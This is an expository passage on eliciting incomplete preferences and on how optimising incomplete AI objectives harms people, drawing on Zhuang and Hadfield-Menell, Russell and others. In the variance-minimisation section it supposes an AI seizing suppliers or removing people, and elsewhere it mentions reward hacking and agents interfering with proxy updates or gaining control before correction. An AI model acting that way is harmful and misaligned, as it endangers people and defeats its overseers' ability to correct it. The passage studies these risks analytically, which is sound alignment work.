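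Choosing from a list takes fewer comparisons than specifying a full utility function. A flat-hunter with 186 flats to consider can find the best one with 185 comparisons, keeping the better of two flats each time. At ten seconds per comparison, that takes about half an hour, however many other flats could exist in theory. Fewer comparisons are usually needed, because the preferences the flat-hunter has already stated will rule out many flats.

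### Ruling options out

Suppose an agent is helping the home-chooser and knows all their effects and interactions except one. The agent knows only that the interaction between the country house and the car, i, lies somewhere between 3 and 8. (It is actually 7.) The country house with neither a car nor a pass stays at 0 and the city flat with both stays at 6.5, which fixes the scale. The utilities are then:

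| | Neither | Car only | Rail pass only | Car and rail pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City flat | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Country house | 0 | 1 + i | 1 | 1.5 + i |

Each value of i from 3 to 8 gives a different utility function compatible with what the agent knows. One option dominates another if its utility is at least as high under every compatible function and higher under at least one. The city flat with both a car and a pass dominates the other three city flats, the country house with neither, and the country house with only a pass. The country house with both dominates the country house with only a car, because its utility is 0.5 higher under every compatible function.

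An agent that looked only at ranges would miss that last comparison, because the ranges overlap. The country house could be worth anything from 4.5 to 9.5 with both, and from 4 to 9 with only a car. But the two utilities depend on the same unknown number, so they rise and fall together.

Dominance rules out six of the eight homes without requiring any questions. The remaining two are the city flat with both, which has a utility of 6.5, and the country house with both, which has a utility between 4.5 and 9.5. A CP-net rules out options in the same way, but its set of compatible utility functions is much larger because it includes every function that agrees with the CP-net's statements.

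### When the person is undecided too

So far we have assumed that the person has a single utility function and the agent doesn't know which one it is. But the person's preferences may themselves be incomplete. The home-chooser might have no view on which of the two remaining homes is better, and might still have none if the city flat came with a free bicycle. This differs from indifference, because someone who was exactly indifferent between the homes would choose the flat once the bicycle was added.

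A set of utility functions can also describe this person. In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) study people who meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions apart from completeness. They prove that for every such person there is a set of utility functions, unique in a precise sense, such that the person finds one lottery at least as good as another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. Economists call this a multi-utility representation. The theorem requires the possible prizes to form a compact metric space, as any finite list of outcomes does.

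A set of utility functions can represent a person's indecision or an agent's ignorance of that person's preferences, and the mathematics is the same in both cases. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, lists both among the reasons for using such sets: people can be unsure of their own tastes, and a planner may have identified their preferences only in part. The difference matters in practice because an agent can ask about preferences it doesn't know, but if the person is undecided and has to answer, they may make something up.

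It also matters for a recent objection to multi-utility theories. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, imagines a consumer who likes both apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. The consumer doesn't prefer trading two oranges for four apples, or two apples for four oranges, to keeping what they have. Suppose their set contains two utility functions, one counting an apple as 1 and an orange as 3, and the other counting an apple as 3 and an orange as 1. Each trade gains 10 under one function and loses 2 under the other. A coin toss between the trades gains 4 on average under both, so the theory requires the consumer to prefer the toss to keeping their fruit.

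Lederman finds this hard to accept, because the toss will leave the consumer with one of the two trades, and they prefer neither. Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance rules out such preferences. Under this principle, a person should prefer one lottery to another only if they prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

The conflict doesn't come from an odd choice of utility functions. Suppose the consumer is neutral about risk whenever only one kind of fruit is at stake. Lederman's argument then goes as follows:

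1. A toss between gaining and losing four apples is exactly as good as keeping what they have. So is a toss between gaining and losing four oranges.
2. By independence, a lottery that gives each of these four results a 25% chance is also exactly as good.
3. Now improve two of the results. Add four oranges to the loss of four apples, and four apples to the loss of four oranges. The lottery is now better than keeping what they have.
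4. In two of the four results the consumer gains four oranges and either keeps their apples or loses four of them. Only apples are at stake between these two, so a toss between them is as good as gaining four oranges and losing two apples. By the same reasoning, the other two results together are as good as gaining four apples and losing two oranges.
5. A toss between those two trades is therefore better than keeping what they have, although neither trade is.

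Someone with incomplete preferences like these has to give up either Negative Dominance or independence. Lederman explores giving up independence and proves that a fairly strong theory without it is consistent. In that theory, a lottery is worth the average of its possible outcomes whenever the person can compare them all with each other. But Lederman has not found a simple formula for the utilities it would use, so it is less convenient than a set of ordinary utility functions. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears instead use a similar principle in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* to argue against many forms of incompleteness in value.

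It is easy to take the idea behind Negative Dominance too far. Suppose a coin decides what the same consumer gets from two gambles:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 1 apple, 2 oranges | 2 apples, 1 orange |
| Gamble B | 2 apples | 2 oranges |

A and B each offer an even chance of two baskets, and each of A's baskets is plainly better than a different one of B's. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that in such cases rationality requires preferring A, even though, whichever way the coin lands, the consumer doesn't prefer the basket A gives to the one B gives. Negative Dominance allows this, since one of A's baskets (one apple and two oranges) is better than one of B's (two oranges).

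None of this is a problem if the consumer has one definite utility function and the agent merely doesn't know what it is. Any function that ranks the toss above keeping the fruit also ranks at least one of the trades above keeping it. The agent doesn't know which trade that is, but can safely recommend the toss.

### Minimax regret

Two homes remain after dominated options are ruled out, and the agent may have to choose between them before learning more. One rule for this situation is minimax regret, which is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's maximum regret is the largest amount by which it falls short of the best alternative under any compatible utility function.

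| | Utility if i = 3 | Utility if i = 8 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| City flat with both | 6.5 | 6.5 | 9.5 − 6.5 = 3 |
| Country house with both | 4.5 | 9.5 | 6.5 − 4.5 = 2 |

The agent therefore chooses the country house, and can promise that the person will lose at most 2 compared with the best choice.

The agent can remove even that risk by asking one question. The two homes are equally good when i is 5, so the agent only has to learn whether the interaction is above 5. It can ask, "Would you rather have the country house or the city flat, with a car and a pass either way?" This person picks the country house. The interaction could still be anything from 5 to 8, and the utility of the house anything from 6.5 to 9.5, but the agent doesn't need to narrow either range to make the decision.

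Other rules can give different answers. An agent that compared the worst possible utilities would choose the city flat, because 6.5 is more than 4.5. Danan, who writes about decisions on behalf of a whole society, explains that requiring every function in the set to agree satisfies the independence condition but leaves some pairs of options unranked, while going by the least favourable function ranks every pair but violates independence. One of Danan's suggestions is to use the worst case only when the functions disagree. Checking for dominance and then choosing by regret follows the same pattern.

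Under minimax regret, adding an option can, awkwardly, change the agent's choice even if the agent doesn't take the new option. Suppose a house in a car-free village comes on the market. It appeals most to people who can enjoy the country without a car, so its value falls steadily from 8 if i is 3 to 5 if i is 8. Its maximum regret is 4.5, so the agent won't choose it. But it raises the country house's maximum regret from 2 to 3.5, because the village house is better by 3.5 when i is 3. The city flat's maximum regret stays at 3, so the agent switches to the city flat. Minimax regret is mainly useful when there is no basis for putting probabilities on the values of i. Someone who has a basis and dislikes this effect can assign the probabilities and maximise expected utility instead.

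### Choosing the next question

It is obvious what to ask in the housing example, but when a model has hundreds of unknown numbers, a program has to choose the questions. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2007) describes a way to do this for GAI models, in which utility is a sum of terms over small groups of attributes.

The numbers in a GAI term have no meaning by themselves, because utility can be moved between terms that share an attribute without changing the total. Braziunas and Boutilier get round this by asking about one group of attributes at a time, with every other attribute that shares a term with the group fixed at a reference level. If thirty attributes form a chain in which each shares a term only with the ones next to it, a question about attributes 7 and 8 has to mention only 6 and 9 as well. This matters because,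 according to research they cite, people can meaningfully compare outcomes on no more than five or six attributes.

Their program uses four types of question. In the housing example, let one group be the home and the car, let the other be the home and the pass, and let the reference outcome be the city flat with neither:

- Local comparison. With no rail pass, would you prefer a city flat with a car or a city flat without one?
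- Local bound. With no rail pass, would you prefer a city flat with a car to a gamble with a 60% chance of a country house with a car, and otherwise a country house without one? These are the best and worst settings of the group, and on that scale the flat is worth 4/8, so this person says no.
- Anchor bound. Would you prefer the country house with only a car to a gamble between the best and worst of all outcomes? The question sets one group to its best (or worst) level and everything else to the reference level, and measures the result on the overall scale.
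- Anchor comparison. Would you prefer the country house with only a car, which is the best setting of one group, or the city flat with only a pass, which is the best setting of the other?

Anchor questions describe complete outcomes and are harder to answer, but they cover only two outcomes per group, however many settings each group has. For all four types of question, the person answers yes or no or picks one of two things, and never has to name a probability or a utility. Each answer narrows the set of compatible utility functions.

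To choose a question, the program finds the option with the smallest maximum regret, along with the rival option and utility function that maximize its regret. Only numbers that affect the difference between these two options are worth asking about. For local bound questions, the program scores each number by multiplying half the width of its possible range by its weight in that difference. It then asks whether the highest-scoring number is above or below the midpoint of its range. This is a rule of thumb and can waste a question. In the housing example, the midpoint is 5.5, and learning that the interaction is below 5.5 would still leave it unclear which home is better, while asking about 5 would settle this whatever the answer.

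Braziunas and Boutilier tested the program on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and about 62 billion possible cars. At ten seconds per car, valuing them all would take nearly 20,000 years. The GAI model had 13 groups of at most five attributes and 378 unknown numbers. With simulated customers, the worst-case regret fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, which a person might answer in a quarter of an hour. Local bound questions were enough to achieve this reduction, but regret reached zero only when the program could also ask anchor questions. Local comparisons alone did less well, but they were very effective for the first ten questions or so and are the easiest type to answer. A second test, on a database of 186 flats with eight attributes, gave similar results. The program took about a second to compute its recommendation after each answer.

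*Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* uses probabilities instead of worst cases. There, Braziunas and Boutilier choose the question with the highest expected value of information, meaning the amount by which its answer is expected to improve the decision. Suppose the agent considers every value of i from 3 to 8 equally likely. The country house then averages 7, so the agent would choose it over the city flat at 6.5. If the agent first asks whether i is above 5, there is a 60% chance of a yes, after which the country house averages 8, and a 40% chance of a no, after which the agent takes the city flat. The expected utility rises to

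(0.6 × 8) + (0.4 × 6.5) = 7.4,

so the question is worth 0.4. Asking about 5.5 would be worth 0.375.

On the same car-rental problem, questions chosen this way cut the error by at least half within 50 questions, while 100 random questions cut it by at most a fifth. But the method looks only one question ahead. After an average of 20 to 30 questions, it found no single question whose answer could change the decision, so it began choosing questions at random, although a combination of answers still might have changed the decision.

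The simulated customers never got tired or confused, so these results show how much information the decision needs, but not whether people could supply it. The program also knew in advance which attributes belonged together. Braziunas and Boutilier say that work remains on identifying these groups, handling inconsistent answers and testing the method on real users.

### Learning bidders' preferences

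Combinatorial auctions are a harder test because a good result depends on several people's preferences at once. Nisan and Segal proved that guaranteeing the best division of many items requires an enormous amount of communication. An auctioneer may still do well with less communication when bidders have the kinds of preferences they tend to have. Researchers now train a model of each bidder on a few answers and use it to decide what to ask next.

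The results depend on how well the model suits the bidders. *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (2019) reports 100% efficiency, meaning the auction achieved the maximum possible total value, in one simulated market with a limit of 100 questions. A quadratic formula, which allows interactions only between pairs of items, describes the bidders' preferences in that market exactly. An established auction format also reached 100% there when bidders followed a suitable strategy.

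Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues (2024), in *Prices, Bids, Values*, combine two types of question. A demand question announces a price for each item and asks which bundle the bidder would buy. A value question names a bundle and asks what it is worth. Their auction asks each bidder 40 demand questions and then 60 value questions. In simulations, these were the average percentages of the maximum value lost:

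| Simulated market | 40 demand, then 60 value questions | 100 value questions | 100 demand questions | Standard clock auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSVM | 0.00 | not reported | 1.77 | 9.60 |
| LSVM | 0.04 | 0.39 | 8.36 | 17.44 |
| SRVM | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| MRVM | 4.81 | 7.77 | 6.94 | 7.53 |

MRVM, the most realistic of the four, is modeled on Canada's 2014 sale of radio spectrum, which raised $5.27 billion. In a sale of that size, two percentage points are worth over $100 million. MRVM is also the market where the new auction still loses nearly 5%, so a hundred well-chosen questions aren't always enough when preferences are complicated.

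The order of the questions matters. At the start, the auctioneer doesn't know which bundles a bidder cares about, so asking the value of random ones reveals little, whereas the answer to a demand question identifies a bundle the bidder wants. But Soumalias and colleagues prove that in some auctions no number of demand questions can achieve much more than half the maximum value. When they reversed the order in their simulations, asking value questions first, efficiency fell by up to five percentage points.

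Switching from one type of question to the other can also do harm. A bidder who chooses a bundle at a price of 10 has shown only that it is worth at least 10 to them. If the auctioneer then asks about another bundle and the bidder values it at 12, the new bundle looks better, even if the old one is worth 30. In the MRVM market, efficiency dropped by 7.3 percentage points at the switch. Soumalias and colleagues prevent the drop by first asking each bidder for the value of the bundle they were about to receive. An agent learning one person's preferences could make the same mistake by favouring an option only because the agent knows more about that option.

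Language models make it possible to ask more open-ended questions. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) give each bidder a language model that questions them and bids for them. A bidder who says they only like red fruit gives the model information about every bundle, which an answer about a single bundle couldn't do. The model then estimates the values of the bundles the bidder hasn't mentioned, and reduces each estimate by a quarter to avoid bidding too much.

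Huang and colleagues tested this on sales of six items, such as tablets and headphones or jams and chutneys, with three bidders in each sale. A standard learning method without a language model took ten interactions per bidder to reach 75% efficiency. A language model that asked only about values and prices took four, and one that began with an open question took two. The language models gave a rough picture of bidders' values sooner, but a combined method needed about ten more interactions than the standard method to determine a bidder's values exactly.

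Six items make only 63 bundles, and a patient bidder could value all of them in about ten minutes, so the experiment is weak evidence about auctions with dozens of items. The bidders were also simulated by GPT-4o mini, the same language model that ran their proxies. It may be easier for a proxy to guess the tastes of a character played by its own model than those of a real person. Huang and colleagues did find that another company's model assigned broadly similar values when given the same bidder descriptions. They also assumed that bidders tell their proxies the truth.

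### Building a whole function from fragments

All these methods need only enough information about a person's preferences to make a good decision. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed going further and using partial information to construct a complete utility function for a person at a given time. Armstrong wants a complete function because an AI system may face unforeseen situations, and because utility functions seem more likely than other kinds of goals to stay the same when a system modifies itself.

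The raw materials are partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes in their own mental model of the world between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Armstrong looks for them in people's thinking because behaviour alone can't determine what someone wants. The construction has four main steps:

1. Collect partial preferences and their strengths, using short hypothetical questions. Long ones might create preferences that weren't there before.
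2. Group similar preferences and use machine learning to extend each group to every possible world.
3. Put the results on a common scale and add them up, giving less weight to judgments about extreme situations.
4. Adjust the weights to fit the person's preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous.

Partial preferences hold everything else equal (ceteris paribus), so adding them up gives wrong results when attributes interact. Armstrong allows conditional preferences, such as "the country, if I have a car", and with enough of those the sum could be correct. But someone has to think to ask about the car, and thirty attributes give 435 pairs to consider.

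Critics have focused on the second step. A person may value happy experiences without knowing which physical systems can have them, and extending that preference to every possible world would require answering that question. This looks more like a problem for philosophy than for machine learning. Armstrong agreed that the machine learning of the time couldn't solve it, but saw it as part of the separate task of working out what a person's concepts refer to.

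There may also be nothing to check the finished function against. Armstrong regards it as a construction, and accepts that other reasonable ways of combining the same fragments would give different functions. The hope is that all of them would avoid disasters, because the fragments would include a strong preference against them. That depends on the second step correctly extending this preference to disasters nobody has imagined. People might also reject the result, since someone told by a machine what they really want is quite likely to disagree. Armstrong suggests involving people in the construction so that they are more willing to accept it.

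I think the proposal is most useful as a list of the conditions needed for success. It is far more than anyone needs for a decision like choosing a home, where the agent can ask.

### When the true function is missing from the set

The guarantees of dominance and minimax regret hold only if the person's actual utility function is in the set the agent considers. If it isn't, the agent can be badly wrong and report no uncertainty.

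A wrong assumption about structure can exclude the true utility function from the set the agent considers. If the agent assumes that nothing interacts and adds up the effects measured from the bare city flat, it wrongly recommends the city. It also calculates a maximum regret of zero, because it has no unknown numbers left. An agent that allowed the country–car interaction to be anything from 0 to 8 would also have started with the city flat, but it would have calculated a maximum regret of 3 and known that it should ask. The wider set keeps the true function in it but requires more questions.

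Unreliable answers can do the same damage. Methods that work with bounds treat every answer as certain and discard every utility function that disagrees with it. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that 40 answers are all correct is about 13%. Further questions may not expose a mistake. Braziunas and Boutilier note that the probabilistic version of their method never asks a question whose answer could contradict an earlier one.

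The agent can tolerate wrong answers better if it treats answers as evidence. Suppose the home-chooser has a 90% chance of answering correctly when asked whether the interaction is above 5, and the agent again starts with a uniform distribution from 3 to 8. A yes then raises the probability that the interaction is above 5 from 60% to 93%, and a no lowers it to 14%. The agent makes the same choices as before, but the question is now worth 0.27 instead of 0.4. Asking more questions, including some repeated in different words, would recover part of the lost value.

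An attribute that nobody has listed is harder to guard against. Suppose the country house lies under a flight path, and the noise lowers its utility for this person by 5. The house with a car and a pass is then worth 3.5, 3 less than the city flat. The agent still calculates zero regret, because the person answered its one question truthfully while picturing a quiet house. More questions about homes, cars and rail passes would not reveal the noise, but spending an afternoon at the house probably would.

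## What happens when an objective leaves out things people value

The agent that overlooked the flight path could only choose from a list, so the worst it could do was recommend a house that was already noisy. An agent that designs and builds houses can do more harm. If thick walls cost more than thin ones and nobody has told the agent that noise matters, it can save money by building thin walls, which makes every house noisier.

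### Leaving an attribute open and giving it no weight

If a partial specification doesn't mention noise, the agent doesn't know how much noise matters to the person. It has to consider utility functions in which noise matters a great deal, so it has a reason to ask. If it can't ask, a rule such as minimax regret may still lead it to avoid very noisy houses. By contrast, an agent with a proxy objective optimises the proxy in place of the person's actual utility function. If the proxy has no term for noise, the agent gives noise a weight of zero and will accept any amount of it for the smallest saving.

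People normally assume that something their instructions don't mention may still matter. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a robot and a human worker who each get a reward for every box they carry across a room. Neither the robot's reward function nor the worker's contract mentions vases, because there were none in the room when they were written. If a vase later appears in the way, the robot will ignore it and may knock it over. The worker will walk around it, knowing that the employer would object if it broke and might charge them for the damage or fire them.

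### Why unmentioned variables go to extremes

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only some of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

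An agent can use up things its objective leaves out without doing any worse on that objective. If making a wall slightly thinner saves a penny, an agent that only minimises cost will make it thinner, and will keep going until it can save no more. The agent has no reason to change a variable that doesn't affect its objective, but most things people value take up money, time, space or energy that could go towards the objective instead.

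An agent with a modest target might seem safer. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers an AI system that has to make 15 widgets instead of as many as possible. Efficient ordinary methods produce 15, so the system has no need to dominate the world's widget industry. But production varies. If v is the number of widgets and the objective is −(v − 15)², its expected value is

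−(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)².

Even when the average is 15, the system can gain by reducing the variance, for example by building spare capacity, taking control of its suppliers or removing people who might get in the way. But it can gain no more than the variance itself, so if the variance is 4, a penalty of 5 for drastic measures would deter it. No fixed penalty would reliably deter a system that maximises v without limit.

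### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when optimising an incomplete objective leaves people worse off. Their model makes these assumptions:

- A person cares about several attributes, and more of each is always better. The attributes can interact in any way that is consistent with this.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so lowering any of them makes room to raise another.
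- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.
- The person gives an agent a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of them.
- The agent changes the world gradually, bringing the proxy as close as possible to its highest attainable value.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves in its first theorem that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state wouldn't be final.

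One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the site starts at (2, 2, 6, 7), with a utility of 17. The first two attributes are the easiest to measure, so the designers tell the agent to maximise their sum. The site ends up at about (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), and utility falls to 14.1. The best possible state is (5, 5, 5, 5), with a utility of 20.

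Utility rises before it falls. Suppose the agent raises the first two attributes together and, once it has used up the spare resources, shrinks the other two in proportion. Utility climbs to almost 20 by the time the first two attributes reach 5, then falls back to 17 when they reach about 6.9. Over the rest of the path, the proxy score rises by less than 0.4 while utility falls by nearly 3. Designers who watched only the proxy would see improvement throughout.

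The size of the loss depends on how far the neglected attributes can fall. If neither can go below b, the final utility is 2b + 2√(50 − b²):

| Floor of the two neglected attributes | Final utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 16 |
| 1.6 | 17 |
| 5 | 20 |

A floor of 1.6, perhaps set by law or by physical limits, is enough to leave the designers no worse off than when they started. Including more attributes in the proxy also helps. With floors of zero, maximising the sum of three attributes gives a utility of 17.3, while maximising one gives 10.

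### When the loss has no limit

The website example is fairly mild because its attributes can't fall below zero. For a worse case, suppose there are two attributes, x and y, and utility is x + y. Reaching level x uses 2ˣ units of a resource, reaching level y uses 2ʸ, and 32 units are available. The best state has both at 4, for a utility of 8. An agent that maximises x alone takes resources from y. Lowering y from 4 to 0 raises x from 4 to 4.95. Lowering y further can never raise x above 5, but the agent keeps doing it for ever smaller gains until y reaches its floor. If the floor is −100, the final utility is about −95.

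Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the general condition for such losses. It covers any utility level u, however low, any incomplete proxy of the kind described, and any attribute the proxy leaves out. In every such case, a low enough floor on the omitted attribute leads the agent to drive utility down to u or below, if and only if the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact for every u. Here, compact means that the set doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, the condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction gives a result that is either impossible or undesirable.

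In the proof, the set of states with a utility of at least u is compact, so one of those states has the highest proxy score. If the unmentioned attribute can go low enough, the agent can start from that state, lower the attribute a bit more, and use the freed resources to raise the proxy score further. The highest proxy scores therefore all belong to states with a utility below u, so the agent, which seeks the highest score, is heading toward those states.

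Without compactness, there may be no loss. Suppose x and y each use one unit of the resource per level, out of a total of 10. The agent can trade y for x indefinitely, and could end up with x at 1,000 and y at −990. Utility would still be 10, the maximum possible. The trades become harmful only if each further gain in x is worth less, or uses more of the resource, than the one before. That is common, since an extra unit of most things is worth less when there is already a lot of it.

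### How much depends on the assumptions

The model assumes that lowering one attribute always frees resources for the others. In practice, one valued thing often supports another. For example, if users leave a site that shows them the same thing every day, an agent that maximises advertising revenue has a reason to keep the content diverse, even though its objective omits diversity. But it will protect diversity only as far as revenue depends on it.

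The theorems also apply only to attributes with zero weight. In the example with costs of 2ˣ and 2ʸ, an agent that maximises x + 0.1y gives y a tenth of its proper weight and still reaches a utility of 6.4, compared with the maximum of 8. With a hundredth of the proper weight, utility is 3.3. With zero weight, only the floor limits the loss. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar contrast in a model where an agent divides its effort among several aspects of quality. If the first bit of effort on each aspect is productive enough, every aspect gets some effort. Otherwise, the agent may abandon some aspects completely.

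Another assumption is that the agent optimises as far as it can. The website would have done very well if the agent had stopped when the first two attributes reached 5. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information a proxy may carry about a person's preferences, there is some proxy that, optimised by some limited amount, does better on average than acting with no information. The proof doesn't show how to find the right amount, and the improvement could be tiny. According to Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Gao and colleagues found experimentally in 2023 that optimising a proxy reward more strongly first improved performance by a more reliable measure and then made it worse.

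### Two repairs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two ways to prevent the loss. The first is to stop the agent from changing anything the proxy leaves out. In the website example, diversity and well-being would stay at 6 and 7, the other two attributes could rise to 2.74 each, and utility would reach 18.5. Raising the proxy then always raises utility, as long as the proxy correctly values the attributes it includes at the current levels of the others. This requires specifying only a small part of the utility function. Interactions with the omitted attributes don't cause errors, because those attributes don't change.

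But it is hard to make an agent preserve things nobody has described to it. Researchers have tried penalising changes to the world in general, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give cases where this would go wrong. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, in which case nobody would care about a broken vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those people, who believe that breaking it would anger the gods and hinder their recovery.

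The second repair is to keep updating the objective. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and either gives the agent a proxy to use until the next check or turns the agent off. Updating alone guarantees nothing, because the agent might destroy a huge amount of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain before the first check. In the worst case, the best the person can do is turn the agent off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices omitted attributes only when doing so raises the proxy.

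With an efficient agent, the person should name the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. In the website example, these are revenue and engagement, because they are low and the resources needed to raise an attribute grow with the square of its level. Once these two have caught up with diversity and well-being, the person should change the proxy or stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small enough steps of this kind always improve utility. But the person has to know what matters most at each point, check often enough to keep up with the agent, and be able to change the proxy without the agent interfering.

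The two repairs work better together. Suppose that at each check the person names the attributes that add the most and the least utility per unit of resources, and the agent leaves the others unchanged. The world then converges on the best possible state, provided that benefits diminish and costs rise in a suitable sense. The person doesn't have to write out the whole utility function in advance, but still has to notice every attribute that matters and judge its current value.

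### Is value fragile?

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape it. The complexity-of-value thesis is about how long a correct description of human values would be, while this claim is about how much we would lose if the description were slightly wrong. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but never gets bored, so it replays a single ideal experience until the end of time. Another has feelings of discovery and love without discovering anything or loving anyone. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them.

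Whether losing one attribute can destroy all value depends on how the attributes interact. When utility is a sum, as in the website example, the state (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) still has 71% of the maximum utility. If utility were instead the product of the four attributes, any state with an attribute at zero, including this one, would have no utility. Consciousness may well work like a factor in a product, since a discovery that nobody experiences seems to have little value. Boredom is a less clear case. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, mentions friends who would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss, or with ideal experiences that have no contact with reality.

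Extremal Goodhart is the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that Carlsmith has seen. A slightly wrong utility function may agree well with the right one over familiar outcomes, but a powerful optimiser searches a much larger space, where the two may no longer be correlated. If they aren't, the outcome that scores highest on the wrong function is, on average, no better than one picked at random. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, because it doesn't explain when and why the correlation breaks down. It would also apply between people, so if small differences in values were enough to break the correlation, most people's ideal futures would be nearly worthless to everyone else. Carlsmith expects many people's ideal futures to be far better than that.

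Katja Grace, who writes about risks from AI, objects that the usual examples involve someone who writes a list of values by hand and forgets a whole item, such as consciousness. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A model trained on many pictures of faces makes other mistakes but usually includes nostrils. Similarly, a model that learned about human flourishing from many examples would probably make less drastic mistakes. In the example with costs of 2ˣ and 2ʸ, a forgotten attribute has a weight of zero and can lead to a utility of −95, while a learned attribute might have a tenth of its proper weight and lead to a utility of 6.4.

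Grace's reply is weakest for attributes that hardly vary in the training data, such as breathable air in choices between homes. Strong optimisation also tends to select cases that the model scores wrongly. For example, an image can get a very high score from a face detector without looking like a face. Grace is unsure that a flawed system would gain control before people could correct it. If they can correct it in time, their position is much like that of someone using Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second repair, and an imperfect objective does less damage.

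### Incomplete contracts

Employers have long had to rely on agents whose instructions are incomplete. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that economists and legal scholars regard this as routinely impossible. People can't foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify everything that matters. Even a simple order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Sometimes both sides leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same point about language models, for which a complete contract would need a reward for every input-output pair.

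Contract theory also explains why a stronger incentive can produce a worse result. In an example from Holmström and Milgrom (1991), a teacher paid according to students' test scores spends less time on creative problem-solving because it is harder to measure. A fixed salary may work better. So if an objective has to leave out something important, rewarding the measurable attributes less, or not at all, can be better.

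Human contracts work despite their gaps because courts and customs supply the missing terms, such as not breaking the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suspect that AI systems will also need to draw on outside norms. They want systems that can work out what a community's norms require in a new situation, since they consider programming in the norms one by one as impossible as writing a complete contract. With this ability, the robot would know that people object to broken vases, but it would also need a reason to act on that knowledge. The worker already has a reason, which is to keep their job and reputation.

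### Arguments against any fixed specification

Some recent papers argue that a fixed objective will fail however carefully people choose it, once the system pursuing it is capable enough. Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information about a person's preferences a proxy must contain to be safe. They assume that the agent knows its environment perfectly and maximises the proxy, but that the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. Identifying one safe outcome is therefore not enough, because it may turn out to be unattainable. The proxy needs a long list of alternatives, and the amount of information must be at least

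D/p.

Here p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, and D measures how much better the proxy must do than an arbitrary objective.

The result can be very large but depends heavily on the numbers. In the simplest version of the model, suppose that one outcome in 1,000 is safe, that each has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, and that the designer wants a safe result at least half the time. D is then about 4 bits, and the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes, which is a sixteenth the size of a language model with eight billion one-byte weights. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive amounts by supposing that specifying a single outcome could take terabytes.

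Marklund and colleagues' main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, the same premise that made a full table of utilities so hard to fill in. A second theorem allows groups of equally good outcomes, but still assumes that knowing one group's value gives no information about another's. They acknowledge this limitation and leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

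*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) objects to fixed specifications on philosophical grounds. Facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to value. Some values, such as liberty and equality, may have no common measure, in which case no single utility function could represent them. A capable system also changes the world in ways that change what our words for values mean. For example, designers may train an assistant to treat explicit approval as consent, but explicit approval isn't enough once the assistant can win people's trust and use it to get them to approve. Spizzirri attributes the problem to "closure", the point at which a specification stops responding to the activity it governs.

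Spizzirri argues that regular retraining doesn't solve the problem, because each update only creates another fixed target, which the system pursues until the next one. But in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a series of fixed targets is enough to reach the best possible state if the updates come often enough and the other conditions hold. The model doesn't cover values whose meaning changes, so Spizzirri's argument is stronger for those values. Spizzirri also admits that the argument doesn't rule out every fixed approach, that nobody knows whether a specification that always stays open to revision is achievable, and that the values of such a system might drift or be manipulated.

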